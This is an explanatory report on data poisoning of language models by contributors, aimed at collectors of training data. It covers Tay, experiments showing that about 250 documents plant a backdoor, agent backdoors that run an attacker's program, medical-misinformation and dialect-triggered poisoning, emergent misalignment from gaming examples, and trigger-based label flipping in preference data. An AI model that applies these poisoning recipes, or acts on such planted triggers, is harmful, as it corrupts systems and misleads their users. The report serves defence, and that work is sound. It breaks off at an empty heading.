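# Data poisoning by malicious contributors, and how to collect training data that resists it

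## What data poisoning by contributors is, and how contributed data shapes a model

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that a model trained on it behaves as an attacker wants. Machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from examples, many of which come from people outside the developer's control. These people write web pages, answer questions for pay, rate a chatbot's replies or correct its mistakes while using it. A contributor is anyone whose text, demonstrations, labels or ratings can enter a training set, including the developer's own employees. A malicious contributor does not need to break into anything, because the developer collects the data and trains on it.

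### The case of Tay

The best-known example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter and two messaging services on March 23, 2016. Microsoft promised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) reports that by the next day Tay had over 50,000 followers and had sent more than 96,000 tweets. By then users had bombarded it with racist and misogynistic remarks, some of them answering a call to action on the message board 4chan, and Tay had posted many such remarks of its own. Microsoft took it offline about 16 hours after launch.

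In its first statement, Microsoft called some of Tay's responses inappropriate and attributed them to how people were interacting with it. Two days after the launch, the company apologised. It blamed a coordinated attack by some users who had exploited a vulnerability, admitted that it had overlooked this kind of attack, and promised to bring Tay back only once it could better anticipate malicious intent.

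Tay learned less of this from its users than the popular story suggests. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) found that many of the nastiest tweets were copies, because a user could make Tay repeat anything by typing "repeat after me". Other remarks came unprompted. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) takes the unprompted remarks as a sign that Tay had absorbed the language of abusive users. That may be right, but Microsoft had also built Tay from public data before the launch, and Tay could have produced the same sentence by clumsily recombining that material. Tay also didn't pick up a consistent outlook. Within 15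 hours it called feminism a "cult" and also said it loved feminism. Only Tay's training records could settle where the unprompted remarks came from, and Microsoft has not published them.

Microsoft's *Six Security Considerations for Machine Learning Solutions* (2023) calls the chatbot Tay an early example of data poisoning, but explains the attack by Tay's repeat function. That explanation doesn't fit the label well, because repeating a sentence on request is a badly chosen feature that Tay would have had even if it had never been trained on tweets. The incident is good evidence that hostile users turn up within hours and coordinate with one another, but poor evidence of how much a model learns from them.

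### How contributed data reach a model

Today's language models learn in stages, and contributors can reach every one of them.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data, mostly text gathered from the web. The model predicts the next word or word fragment in a passage, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the prediction. Over billions of repetitions, the model learns grammar, facts, styles of writing and many associations between them. Anyone who can publish on the web can contribute to this data. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who edit online encyclopaedias or use search-engine tricks to steer developers' crawlers towards pages they have planted.

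Supervised fine-tuning then turns this predictor of text into something that follows instructions. The developer supplies example inputs paired with the desired outputs, and training makes those outputs more likely. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives the standard formula. Training minimises the average of

−log π(y | x),

where x is the instruction, y is the contributor's response, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to that response. If the model gives the response a probability of 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6; once training has raised the probability to 0.5, the penalty is down to about 0.7. Nothing in the formula stands for whether y is true, or for who wrote it, so a poisoned pair pulls on the model exactly as an honest one does. Developers often get these pairs from crowdsourcing platforms or open-source communities, and *Security in the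 Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the difficulty of vetting them is what gives an attacker the opening.

Preference data work less directly. A contributor sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, or a user clicks a thumbs up or thumbs down. In the classic method, the developer uses these choices to train a second model, called the reward model, to give preferred answers higher scores. Those scores then guide further training of the language model. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the choices themselves. Training on preferences mostly changes which answers the model tends to give, among those it could already produce. This affects how blunt or cautious it is and what it refuses. A dishonest rating can affect much more than the answer it concerns, because the reward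 model goes on to score thousands of answers that no person rated.

The last route is the recorded demonstration. A person books a flight or repairs a piece of software while a program records the screen, clicks and keystrokes. Alternatively, a software agent does the task and the developer keeps the successful runs. Training on these recordings is usually supervised fine-tuning again, with the state of the screen as x and the next action as y. Mistakes can do more harm here because the resulting model sends messages and deletes files, while a chatbot only writes text. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) notes that earlier studies of poisoned pretraining looked only at the text chatbots produce, and examines whether planted web text can also lead a finished agent to take a harmful action. Poisoning at later stages of training is already known to do this. The paper cites successful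 attacks through fine-tuning data made for agents, and one by Zhang and Pei in which a tampered agent leaked stored user data through its tools.

It is risky to rely on a later training stage to undo the effects of poisoned data that slipped into an earlier one. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained hidden behaviours into language models and found that these behaviours survived later safety training on clean data.

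### What poisoned data can do

The crudest kind of damage is a general loss of quality. If contributors swap the labels "dog" and "parrot" on enough photographs, an image classifier gets worse at telling the two animals apart in any picture. For language models, the equivalent is junk text. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) describes experiments that poisoned a pretraining corpus with gibberish and with text that switches language. A model's sensitivity to the poison depended on its size and on how far its training had progressed. Attacks of this sort are easy to notice. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), notes that label flipping may require changing a large share of the data, and that the resulting drop usually shows up in ordinary measures such as accuracy.

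Poisoning can also teach a model false beliefs about a narrow subject. Zhao and colleagues give the example of incorrect treatment guidelines added to the data used to adapt a model to medicine. Such a model could answer most medical questions well but be dangerously wrong about one disease, and those errors would barely lower its average score over a thousand questions.

Poisoning can also make a system insult people or help with things it should refuse. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes how a group of extremists labelled pictures of portable ovens on wheels as "Jewish baby strollers" to poison Google's image search. A poisoned chatbot might similarly answer a harmless question with a slur.

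The fourth kind is the backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Gu and colleagues built the first one in 2017. They added a small sticker to some training photographs of stop signs and relabelled those photographs "speed limit". The trained classifier read ordinary stop signs correctly but misread those with the sticker. In text, the trigger can be a rare word or a phrase. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) also describes triggers based on a sentence's syntax rather than a fixed string. A backdoor does not need much data; about 250 documents have been enough to plant a simple one in a language model.

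A backdoored model passes ordinary tests because those tests do not contain the trigger. If a trigger phrase occurs in one of every million genuine questions, a test of 10,000 questions has about a one per cent chance of including it, and one strange answer among 10,000 would not noticeably change the score. Attackers also want to keep the score unchanged. Fendley and colleagues list "clean performance", meaning how closely the poisoned model matches a clean one on normal inputs, among the measures attackers use to judge their own work. Large models make this easy because they can memorise a few peculiar examples without getting worse at anything else. The attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted, would expose the backdoor. But measuring it requires putting the trigger in the test, and usually only the attacker knows the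 trigger.

Developers often make the problem worse by taking their training and test data from the same pool. If the pool contains poisoned examples, the test set probably does too. In those examples the attacker's answers count as correct, so a backdoored model gets credit for giving them.

Data poisoning predates language models. NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when Perdisci and colleagues fed misleading network traffic to a system that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. Two years later Nelson and colleagues showed that an attacker could make a spam filter that learns from incoming mail block normal correspondence by sending it spam full of words found in such correspondence. Cinà and colleagues describe a commercial variant, in which a firm floods a customer with spam that mentions a rival's name until the customer's filter discards the rival's genuine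 emails. In 2012 Biggio and colleagues studied attacks on support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes by the boundary with the widest margin on either side. They treated the attack as an optimisation problem and computed which false training examples would do the classifier the most harm.

### Malicious, careless, dishonest and dissenting contributors

Anyone who could send an email could contribute training data to those spam filters, and the filters had no information about why a message contained the words it did. Collectors who pay people for data face much the same problem. A rater might compare two answers to a question about vaccines and prefer the factually wrong one. She may have misread it. She may be paid by the item and click on the left-hand answer every time. She may have read both carefully and believe that the official advice is mistaken. Or she may be working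 for someone who wants the model to spread the false claim. The database records the same preference in all four cases, so the effect on training is the same.

A longer record of a contributor's work makes it somewhat easier to tell an attacker from someone who is careless or cheating for pay. Careless mistakes tend to be spread across all subjects, and people who cheat for pay often work implausibly fast or leave a mechanical pattern. But an attacker and an honest dissenter can look alike even over hundreds of tasks, since both may be accurate in general and consistently disagree with everyone else on a single topic. A patient attacker will also do plenty of honest work between attacks. Some attacks don't involve wrong answers at all. In clean-label poisoning, every example carries a label that a human checker would approve, and the harm comes from which examples the attacker chose or how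 they subtly altered them.

In a theoretical result that NIST summarises, Khaddaj and colleagues similarly showed that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. A statistical filter can detect that a cluster of examples is unusual, but it cannot determine why somebody wrote them.

Each kind of contributor calls for a different response. Careless workers need clearer instructions, and cheats should lose the job. Everything an attacker has contributed is suspect. A dissenter's ratings ought to stay, at least on questions where informed people differ, because a collector who expels everyone in the minority ends up with data that record little besides the collector's own opinions. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), Microsoft's guidance for security reviews,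 says teams should be able to tell anomalous entries from malicious ones, and asks how they would handle "properly formatted but overtly biased data, such as from trolls". The data alone will seldom show whether an entry is malicious, so the useful evidence is mostly about circumstances: which account sent the entry and when, what else that account has done, and whether several other accounts sent nearly the same thing within the hour.

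### What a controlled collection environment is

Such evidence exists only if someone arranged to collect it. Cinà and colleagues write that data should ideally come from a "controlled and safe environment", but that many organisations lack the time and money for this. Collectors need a more exact definition. A controlled collection environment is a setting in which the collector decides who contributes, what they see, what they can enter, and what is recorded.

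In Tay's case, the public effectively made the first three. Anyone with an account could contribute. Everyone could see Tay's replies, so a troll who found a phrasing that worked could show it to all the others within minutes. Users could enter any text, including a command that nobody outside Microsoft had a good reason to use.

An attacker has less control in a rating task run for a fixed group of people whose identity the collector has checked. The software assigns questions to each rater at random, so an attacker cannot pick the topic. Raters press one of two buttons and may be able to add a comment, but they do not see one another's choices or what the model learned from them. For each entry, the system stores the account, the time, the version of the task and any later change. Together these make up the entry's provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from and who has handled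 it since. A malicious rater can still press the wrong button, but she cannot choose which questions she gets or plant a trigger in the text. If someone later discovers what she did, the collector can remove every entry she made.

The four decisions can be made separately, and most projects make some of them and leave the others to chance. A company that scrapes the web decides almost nothing except what to record. A company that trains on its own users' feedback chooses which feedback buttons to offer but has little control over who those users are.

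## How few bad documents or demonstrations can corrupt a model

In experiments published in 2025, a fixed number of poisoned documents was enough to plant a simple backdoor in a model, however much clean text surrounded them. Collectors usually state their tolerance for bad data as a percentage, but a percentage limit doesn't reliably prevent such backdoors. A limit such as one faulty entry in a thousand does work for scattered mistakes and junk text, because the other 999 entries outweigh the bad one.

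### 250 documents at every model size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. This came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest models and 260 billion for the largest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. This made 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents, and they ran each combination three times.

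Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned this pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared and produce gibberish afterwards. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict. At a perplexity of 50, each token is on average as hard to guess as a random pick from 50 equally likely candidates. The researchers counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text is visibly incoherent by then.

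With 100 poisoned documents the attack failed at every size. With 250 it worked at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens,

or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's data, a share about 22 times as large, and the attack worked no better there.

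The timing also suggests that the attack takes effect once a model has trained on a certain number of poisoned documents. Charts from Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, show that with 250 poisoned documents, perplexity began to rise 45% to 75% of the way through training, depending on the model. With 500, it began to rise after 20% to 25%. In both cases, the models had trained on about 100 to 190 poisoned documents by then. The runs with 100 documents probably ended before the models had trained on enough of them.

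Training from scratch is expensive, so Souly and colleagues made finer comparisons by resuming the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. This time the trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German. Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack succeeded about equally often on models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples. They also poisoned copies of Pythia saved early, halfway and near the end of its original training. Four fully poisoned batches were enough each time, so long earlier training on clean text gave no protection.

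### Why the count can matter more than the rate

Those experiments establish the pattern for two simple backdoors, but not its cause. Pretraining minimises the same −log probability penalty as supervised fine-tuning, and part of an explanation follows from that. Suppose k documents continue a certain passage with X, and m documents continue the same passage with something else. If p is the probability that the model gives to X, the total penalty is

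−k log p − m log(1 − p),

which is smallest when p = k/(k + m). If a trigger phrase occurs nowhere else in the data, m is zero and the best p is 1, whether the corpus holds a million documents or a billion. Now let X be a false claim about vaccines. Many honest documents contradict it, m is large, and p settles near the false claim's share of what the corpus contains on that question. Clean data dilute a poison when they disagree with it, and ordinary web text has nothing to say about a phrase that only the attacker uses.

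This calculation shows where training would end up if it ran for long enough, but not how many examples it takes to get there. Souly and colleagues conjecture that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps that include poisoned data. In support of this, they found that the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when they put more of them in each batch. That is expected if the number of steps matters, because the same examples then fill fewer batches. They also point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text. They did not test either mechanism directly.

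General loss of quality behaves differently. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* measures how much a model's perplexity on clean text rises when part of its pretraining data is junk. The relative increase Δ roughly follows

Δ ≈ C εᵃ,

where ε is the poisoning rate and C and a are constants fitted to the measurements. Here the damage depends on the rate. If a were 2, the value that simple smooth models predict, halving the share of junk would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they varied from model to model, so nobody can read a universal safe percentage off this formula.

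Clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for requests that mentioned a particular first name. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the lists. Earlier research had shown that a model can pick up traits from such lists, which contain no German, when it starts from the same parameters as the model that wrote them. But this copy never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for requests with other names or none, the copy gave German answers to 72% of everyday questions containing the trigger name and to none of the others. Training for just as long on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone had no effect, and training on twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German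 at most 4% of the time.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small statistical model. In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always occur together, so training cannot tell which of them goes with German and mostly credits the task. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves only the name. In their model, the share of the trait that the copy picks up is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c)),

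where nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data on exactly the same task. The constants a and c stand for how strongly training resists changing what the model associates with the task and with the name. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%, while 100,000 unrelated ones leave it at 3%.

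The formula is a hypothesis, and it cannot explain why very large amounts of poison sometimes work without clean data. The effect also appeared in a simple image classifier. After training on 500 digits with a white patch and a false label of 7, the classifier classified 9.8% of other patched digits as 7. Adding 9,000 matching digits with correct labels and no patch raised this to 60.5%. The language model experiments covered only fine-tuning of small models, so it is unknown whether anything similar happens in pretraining.

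### Poisoned demonstrations in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger was present. For every poisoned example they included a harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal. They also added harmless examples, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000. The number of poisoned examples again decided the outcome. Their fitted curve for the attack success rate is

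0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. With 40 poisoned examples, it gives 85% in a dataset of 1,000 and 84% in one of 100,000. With only 10, the figures are 19% and 7%. Dilution therefore helps against an attack that was already weak and does almost nothing against one slightly larger. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit the same measurements, so the curve is no guide outside the range they tested.

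They repeated the exercise with GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, using the switch to German. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, between 50 and 90 poisoned ones were enough to make the attack succeed more than 80% of the time. The number needed depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model. At the highest rate, 20 poisoned examples had the same effect as 90 at the lowest. Someone who collects demonstrations for a client may never learn which rate the client used, and so cannot know which number applies.

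### A harder behaviour needs more poison

Printing gibberish and switching language are among the simplest things a backdoor can do. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviour needs more data, and their largest model was far smaller than today's leading systems. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published a year later, examines more complex behaviour, but in still smaller models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers pretrained each model on 100 billion tokens and turned it into an agent that types commands into a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program.

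Poisoning 0.1% of the corpus, about 500,000 documents, worked much better with one kind of trigger than with another. When the trigger was a company's name in a file path, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests. When it was a rare string of characters, the figure was 10.5%. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the figure for the rare string fell to 1.4% in a single run, a much weaker effect than the gibberish attack achieved with a tenth as many documents.

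The figure of 250 documents therefore doesn't apply to every backdoor. We can't tell from this experiment whether the harder behaviour depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the corpus, because the corpus stayed the same size and both fell together. The experiment does suggest that larger models are no safer. With the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the next and 92.7% in the largest, although all three were trained on the same amount of poisoned and clean text. Success also depended on how the poison was written. Documents that stated the malicious rule in ordinary prose, as if describing a routine procedure, produced the 92.7% rate, while imitation chat transcripts that acted it out produced 3.2%. A reviewer who looks only for odd conversations would miss the more effective kind.

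For web data, the attacker's main obstacle may be getting a poisoned page into the training set at all, rather than the number of documents needed. Anthropic points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned page could simply make it longer. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that it is feasible to get poisoned text into training data through public comment sections.

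### How far later clean training removes a backdoor

The effect of poisoned examples depends on when they appear in training. In the Llama experiments by Souly and colleagues, attacks worked best when the poisoned examples were spread throughout fine-tuning. Examples placed at the end worked about as well if there were at least 100 of them. Those placed at the beginning mostly lost their effect, and 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack success rate close to zero. When the learning rate shrank towards the end of training, late poison also failed. In one comparison, however, 20 poisoned examples were enough at the beginning but not at the end, and the researchers have no good explanation.

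In pretraining, the backdoor faded more slowly. Souly and colleagues trained poisoned versions of Pythia on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate fell, in one experiment roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further drop took longer than the last. Models that started near 100% lost the backdoor at different speeds, depending on how the poison had been mixed into their training data.

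Clean examples aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. Fine-tuning the poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo on 100 German questions with English answers was enough to push the attack success rate below 30%. With 2,000 such examples, Pythia's rate fell almost to zero. The team could choose these examples because it knew which behaviour it wanted to remove, but a collector who has been attacked usually doesn't know this.

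Other experiments differ on whether later training deactivates a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* describes a backdoor planted by poisoning 2% of the refusal examples in supervised fine-tuning. Its attack success rate was above 90% until later training on clean preference data deactivated it. In *Agentic Backdoors*, the file-path trigger worked for 92.0% of requests after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after clean preference training and 92.7% after a final stage that rewarded successful commands.

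The subject matter of the clean data may explain the difference. The preference data that removed the refusal backdoor were about declining harmful requests, so they contradicted what the attacker had taught. The agents' clean training covered how to use a terminal and how to be harmless in conversation. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* suggests that this training never corrected the planted rule about what to do in one specific situation. If so, a later training stage is a reasonable safeguard only against poison on the subjects it covers.

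### False medical claims in training data

An attacker who wants a model to spread a falsehood to everyone doesn't need a trigger. Alber and colleagues at New York University tested this kind of attack in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. As TechSpot reports, they used the Pile, a widely used collection of training text, and chose 20 topics each in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on a chosen topic with convincing medical misinformation written by GPT-3.5. Models trained on the altered text made more false statements about the targeted topics and also produced more harmful content about medical topics the researchers had not targeted.

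The researchers then reduced the amount of misinformation. Replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%, a result Tangermann quotes in *Poison the AI Well*. This took 2,000 articles, which cost five dollars to generate. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks they tried, and neither careful prompting nor later instruction tuning repaired them.

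A rise of 4.8% is small compared with the near-certain success of a good backdoor, but it affects every patient who asks about the subject. The researchers also built a filter that compares a model's statements with a database of established medical relationships. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review article, the filter caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Such a filter can protect users, but it doesn't remove the false information from the model.

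The attack was more concentrated than the 0.001% figure suggests. The 60 topics together appeared in about 4.5% of the Pile's documents. If vaccines were an average topic among them, they would account for roughly 0.075% of the corpus, and the planted articles would make up about 1/75 of the training text on vaccines.

The study assumes, without testing it, that the rate of poisoned articles matters more than the count. It estimates that the same attack on a version of Llama 2 trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles and cost less than 100 dollars. The 40,000 figure is the original 2,000 articles multiplied by 20, because the corpus is 20 times as large. If false claims behaved like the gibberish backdoor, 2,000 articles would still be enough.

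Their assumption is probably the better one, since honest medical text contradicts the poison. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) offers some evidence from open models whose training data anyone can search. For disputed medical claims, a model's tendency to repeat a claim tracked the share of documents supporting it more closely than their number. This is a correlation in existing data, and popular falsehoods may differ from neglected ones in other ways. In the same paper, results also depended heavily on how the questions were worded. For questions directly about the evidence for unsupported claims, 85% of the models' answers denied the claims and 10% supported them. For questions that took the claims for granted, only 54% denied them and 31% supported them.

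### Insults tied to a dialect

In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) wrote requests in African American Vernacular English and paired them with answers that expressed one of ten racist stereotypes. They added between 4 and 200 of these pairs to about 4,000 or 15,000 ordinary instruction examples and fine-tuned several small models on the result. This is technically a backdoor with the dialect as its trigger, but the attacker doesn't have to set it off, because people who speak the dialect do so whenever they use the model.

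An automatic classifier then scored how toxic the models' answers were. The scores below are for requests in the dialect, and higher is worse.

| Clean examples | Poisoned examples | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | Mistral, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0 | 0.6 | 5.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| about 4,000 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| about 4,000 | 40 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 0.8 | 10.8 |
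| about 4,000 | 200 | 23.8 | 35.1 | 2.5 | 14.5 |
| 15,000 | 50 | 1.0 | 16.6 | 0.9 | 10.1 |
| 15,000 | 100 | 4.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 12.2 |
| 15,000 | 200 | 66.1 | 2.4 | 24.1 | 20.0 |

Abbas and colleagues conclude that even minimal poisoning significantly raises toxicity, and that larger models are more susceptible. The table only partly supports these conclusions. Four poisoned examples clearly affected only Mistral, and the larger Llama model had a lower toxicity score with 4 or 40 poisoned examples than with none. With 200 poisoned examples among 15,000, the smaller Llama model was far more toxic than the larger one. It is also unclear from the results whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the dataset matters more. The same 200 examples did more harm in the larger dataset for three of the models and far less for the fourth. The table doesn't show how much results vary between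 repeated runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

At the highest doses, though, every model got worse in at least one of the two datasets. The damage also affected people who don't use the dialect. With 200 poisoned examples among 4,000, the smaller Llama model's score for the same requests in standard American English rose from 0.3 to 11.5.

Abbas and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to look for the ten stereotypes in the answers. It found them in 34% of Qwen's answers after four poisoned examples, although the toxicity score had not risen. The paper gives no such figure for the unpoisoned Qwen, so it is unclear how much of this the poison caused. The result does show that a filter for offensive words can let through answers that politely describe someone as lazy or criminal.

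### When narrow bad examples change conduct broadly

The poisoned Llama models also complied with requests for racist material, which the clean versions refused, and they used slurs that appeared in none of the poisoned examples. Training on one narrow kind of bad answer seems to have weakened their refusals in general.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user, and found that the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. They called this kind of broad change emergent misalignment. Because of it, people collecting training data can't assume that bad demonstrations will affect only the task they came from.

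Clarke and colleagues tested how such a change depends on the rest of the data. In their bad examples, the assistant games the marking criterion of a small task instead of doing the task properly, and an instruction openly asks it to do so. Including this instruction is a known precaution, meant to tie the bad behaviour to the request for it. Each training set had 970 examples. A judging model then scored the trained models' answers to unrelated questions for signs of misalignment, such as hostility to people.

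When all 970 examples were bad, the precaution appeared to work. Under the special instruction, 6.7% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When only 194 examples (20%) were bad and the rest were honest answers to similar tasks under a normal instruction, the misalignment rate under the special instruction was 15.7%. Under the normal instruction it was 4.5%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. Replacing the honest answers with a common set of general instructions reduced the rate under the special instruction to 9.7%, and replacing them with mathematics problems eliminated the effect.

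Adding clean data can also hide an obvious problem. In another of their experiments, training on risky financial advice made a model broadly misaligned. When the researchers attached a trigger to the bad advice and mixed in general instruction data, the misalignment appeared only when the trigger was present. A developer who notices bad behaviour and responds by adding good examples may end up with a model that passes the tests but is still misaligned.

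### Setting a tolerance for bad data

A percentage limit still makes sense for careless mistakes and junk, because the damage they do grows with their share of the data. It also seems to suit preference data better than demonstrations. For false claims, the collector should calculate the percentage within each sensitive topic, because 0.001% of a corpus can be more than 1% of its text about vaccines.

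To guard against backdoors, a collector has to limit the number of examples that share a pattern, rather than just the overall error rate. An error rate of 0.1% in a set of 200,000 demonstrations allows 200 bad examples. Unrelated mistakes by 200 different people would hardly affect the model, but 200 examples written by one person, all containing the same unusual phrase, would be more than twice the number needed to train a simple backdoor into GPT-3.5-turbo. Someone who completes 20 demonstrations a day can supply 100 in a working week.

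No published number is a safe limit. In pretraining, 100 poisoned documents were too few to make a model produce gibberish, but 20 demonstrations were enough to make one switch languages when the learning rate was high. Filters should also be judged by how many poisoned examples they miss. If an attacker submits 1,000 and a filter catches 90% of them, 100 remain, so limiting how much any one person can contribute may do more good than a somewhat better filter.

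A collector who suspects a batch should remove it, since adding clean data may not weaken the poison and may even strengthen it. Training a small model on the batch alone is a poor test of whether it is safe. The German number lists would have passed, so a trial run has to include the clean examples the batch would be mixed with.

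## How dishonest ratings corrupt a model trained on preferences

A rater who only compares answers can be dishonest only by picking the worse one, which researchers call flipping a label. She can't add false statements or slurs to the training data. In the best-known experiment, about 200 flipped labels reversed a reward model's judgement on prompts that contained a trigger. It took about 2,100 to change the chatbot that learned from the reward model's scores. Random flips do much less damage than flips chosen by an attacker.

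### What one flipped label does

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score r. For each comparison, training reduces the penalty

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The function σ converts the gap between the two scores into a probability, namely the reward model's estimate that a rater would make this choice.

Suppose the model currently scores a safe answer 3 and a harmful answer 1. The gap is 2, and σ(2) is 0.88. Training pushes on the gap with a force equal to the slope of the penalty, or how fast the penalty falls as the gap changes. If the rater picks the safe answer, the penalty is 0.13 and training widens the gap with a force of 1 − 0.88 = 0.12. If she picks the harmful answer, the penalty is 2.13 and training narrows the gap with a force of 0.88. The flipped label reverses the push and makes it about seven times as strong, because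 it contradicts what the model has already learned.

Honest labels limit the damage when they cover the same kind of comparison. If a share ε of those labels is dishonest, the opposing pushes balance at a gap of

log((1 − ε)/ε).

The gap between the safe answer's score and the unsafe answer's is 2.2 with 10% of the labels flipped, 0.85 with 30% and zero with 50%, so the safe answer keeps the higher score until half the labels are dishonest. As in pretraining, a trigger removes this protection.

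### A malicious rater with a trigger

Most later work on dishonest raters builds on an experiment in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023). The attacker is a paid rater who writes her own prompts and compares two answers to each. She adds a trigger to a harmful request and marks the more harmful answer as better, hoping that the finished chatbot will obey any harmful request that contains the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

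Collecting new ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers altered a public dataset from Anthropic, in which raters had picked the less harmful of two answers. They added the trigger to a random selection of its roughly 42,500 prompts and swapped the labels. They then trained reward models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and tested them on about 2,200 other comparisons, with and without the trigger. Accuracy below is the percentage of test comparisons in which the model gave the less harmful answer the higher score.

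| Poisoning rate | Poisoned comparisons | 7B model, no trigger | 7B model, trigger | 13B model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5 | 42.5 | 45.1 |
| 1% | about 425 | 74.6 | 42.3 | 42.0 |
| 3% | about 1,280 | 74.1 | 38.2 | 29.5 |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 74.4 | 28.2 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1 | 27.2 | 28.4 |

At two minutes per comparison, one person could produce 212 poisoned comparisons in about seven hours. With that many, the smaller model preferred the harmful answer in 57.5% of the triggered comparisons. If the trigger had fully reversed the model's judgement, that figure would have been about 73%, which is its accuracy without the trigger. The poisoned models came close to full reversal only at a poisoning rate of 5%. Without the trigger, the smaller model's accuracy never fell below its starting level and the larger model's dropped by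 at most 1.6 points, so a developer who tested only on ordinary prompts would have had little reason for suspicion.

The choice of trigger made little difference. The researchers tried six others, including a single character, and all of them worked. Poisoning only the most harmful conversations was not consistently more effective than poisoning random ones. Compared with random selection, it reduced accuracy less at 0.5% poisoning (to 49.1%) and more at 3% (to 29.0%).

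### Why the chatbot is harder to corrupt than the reward model

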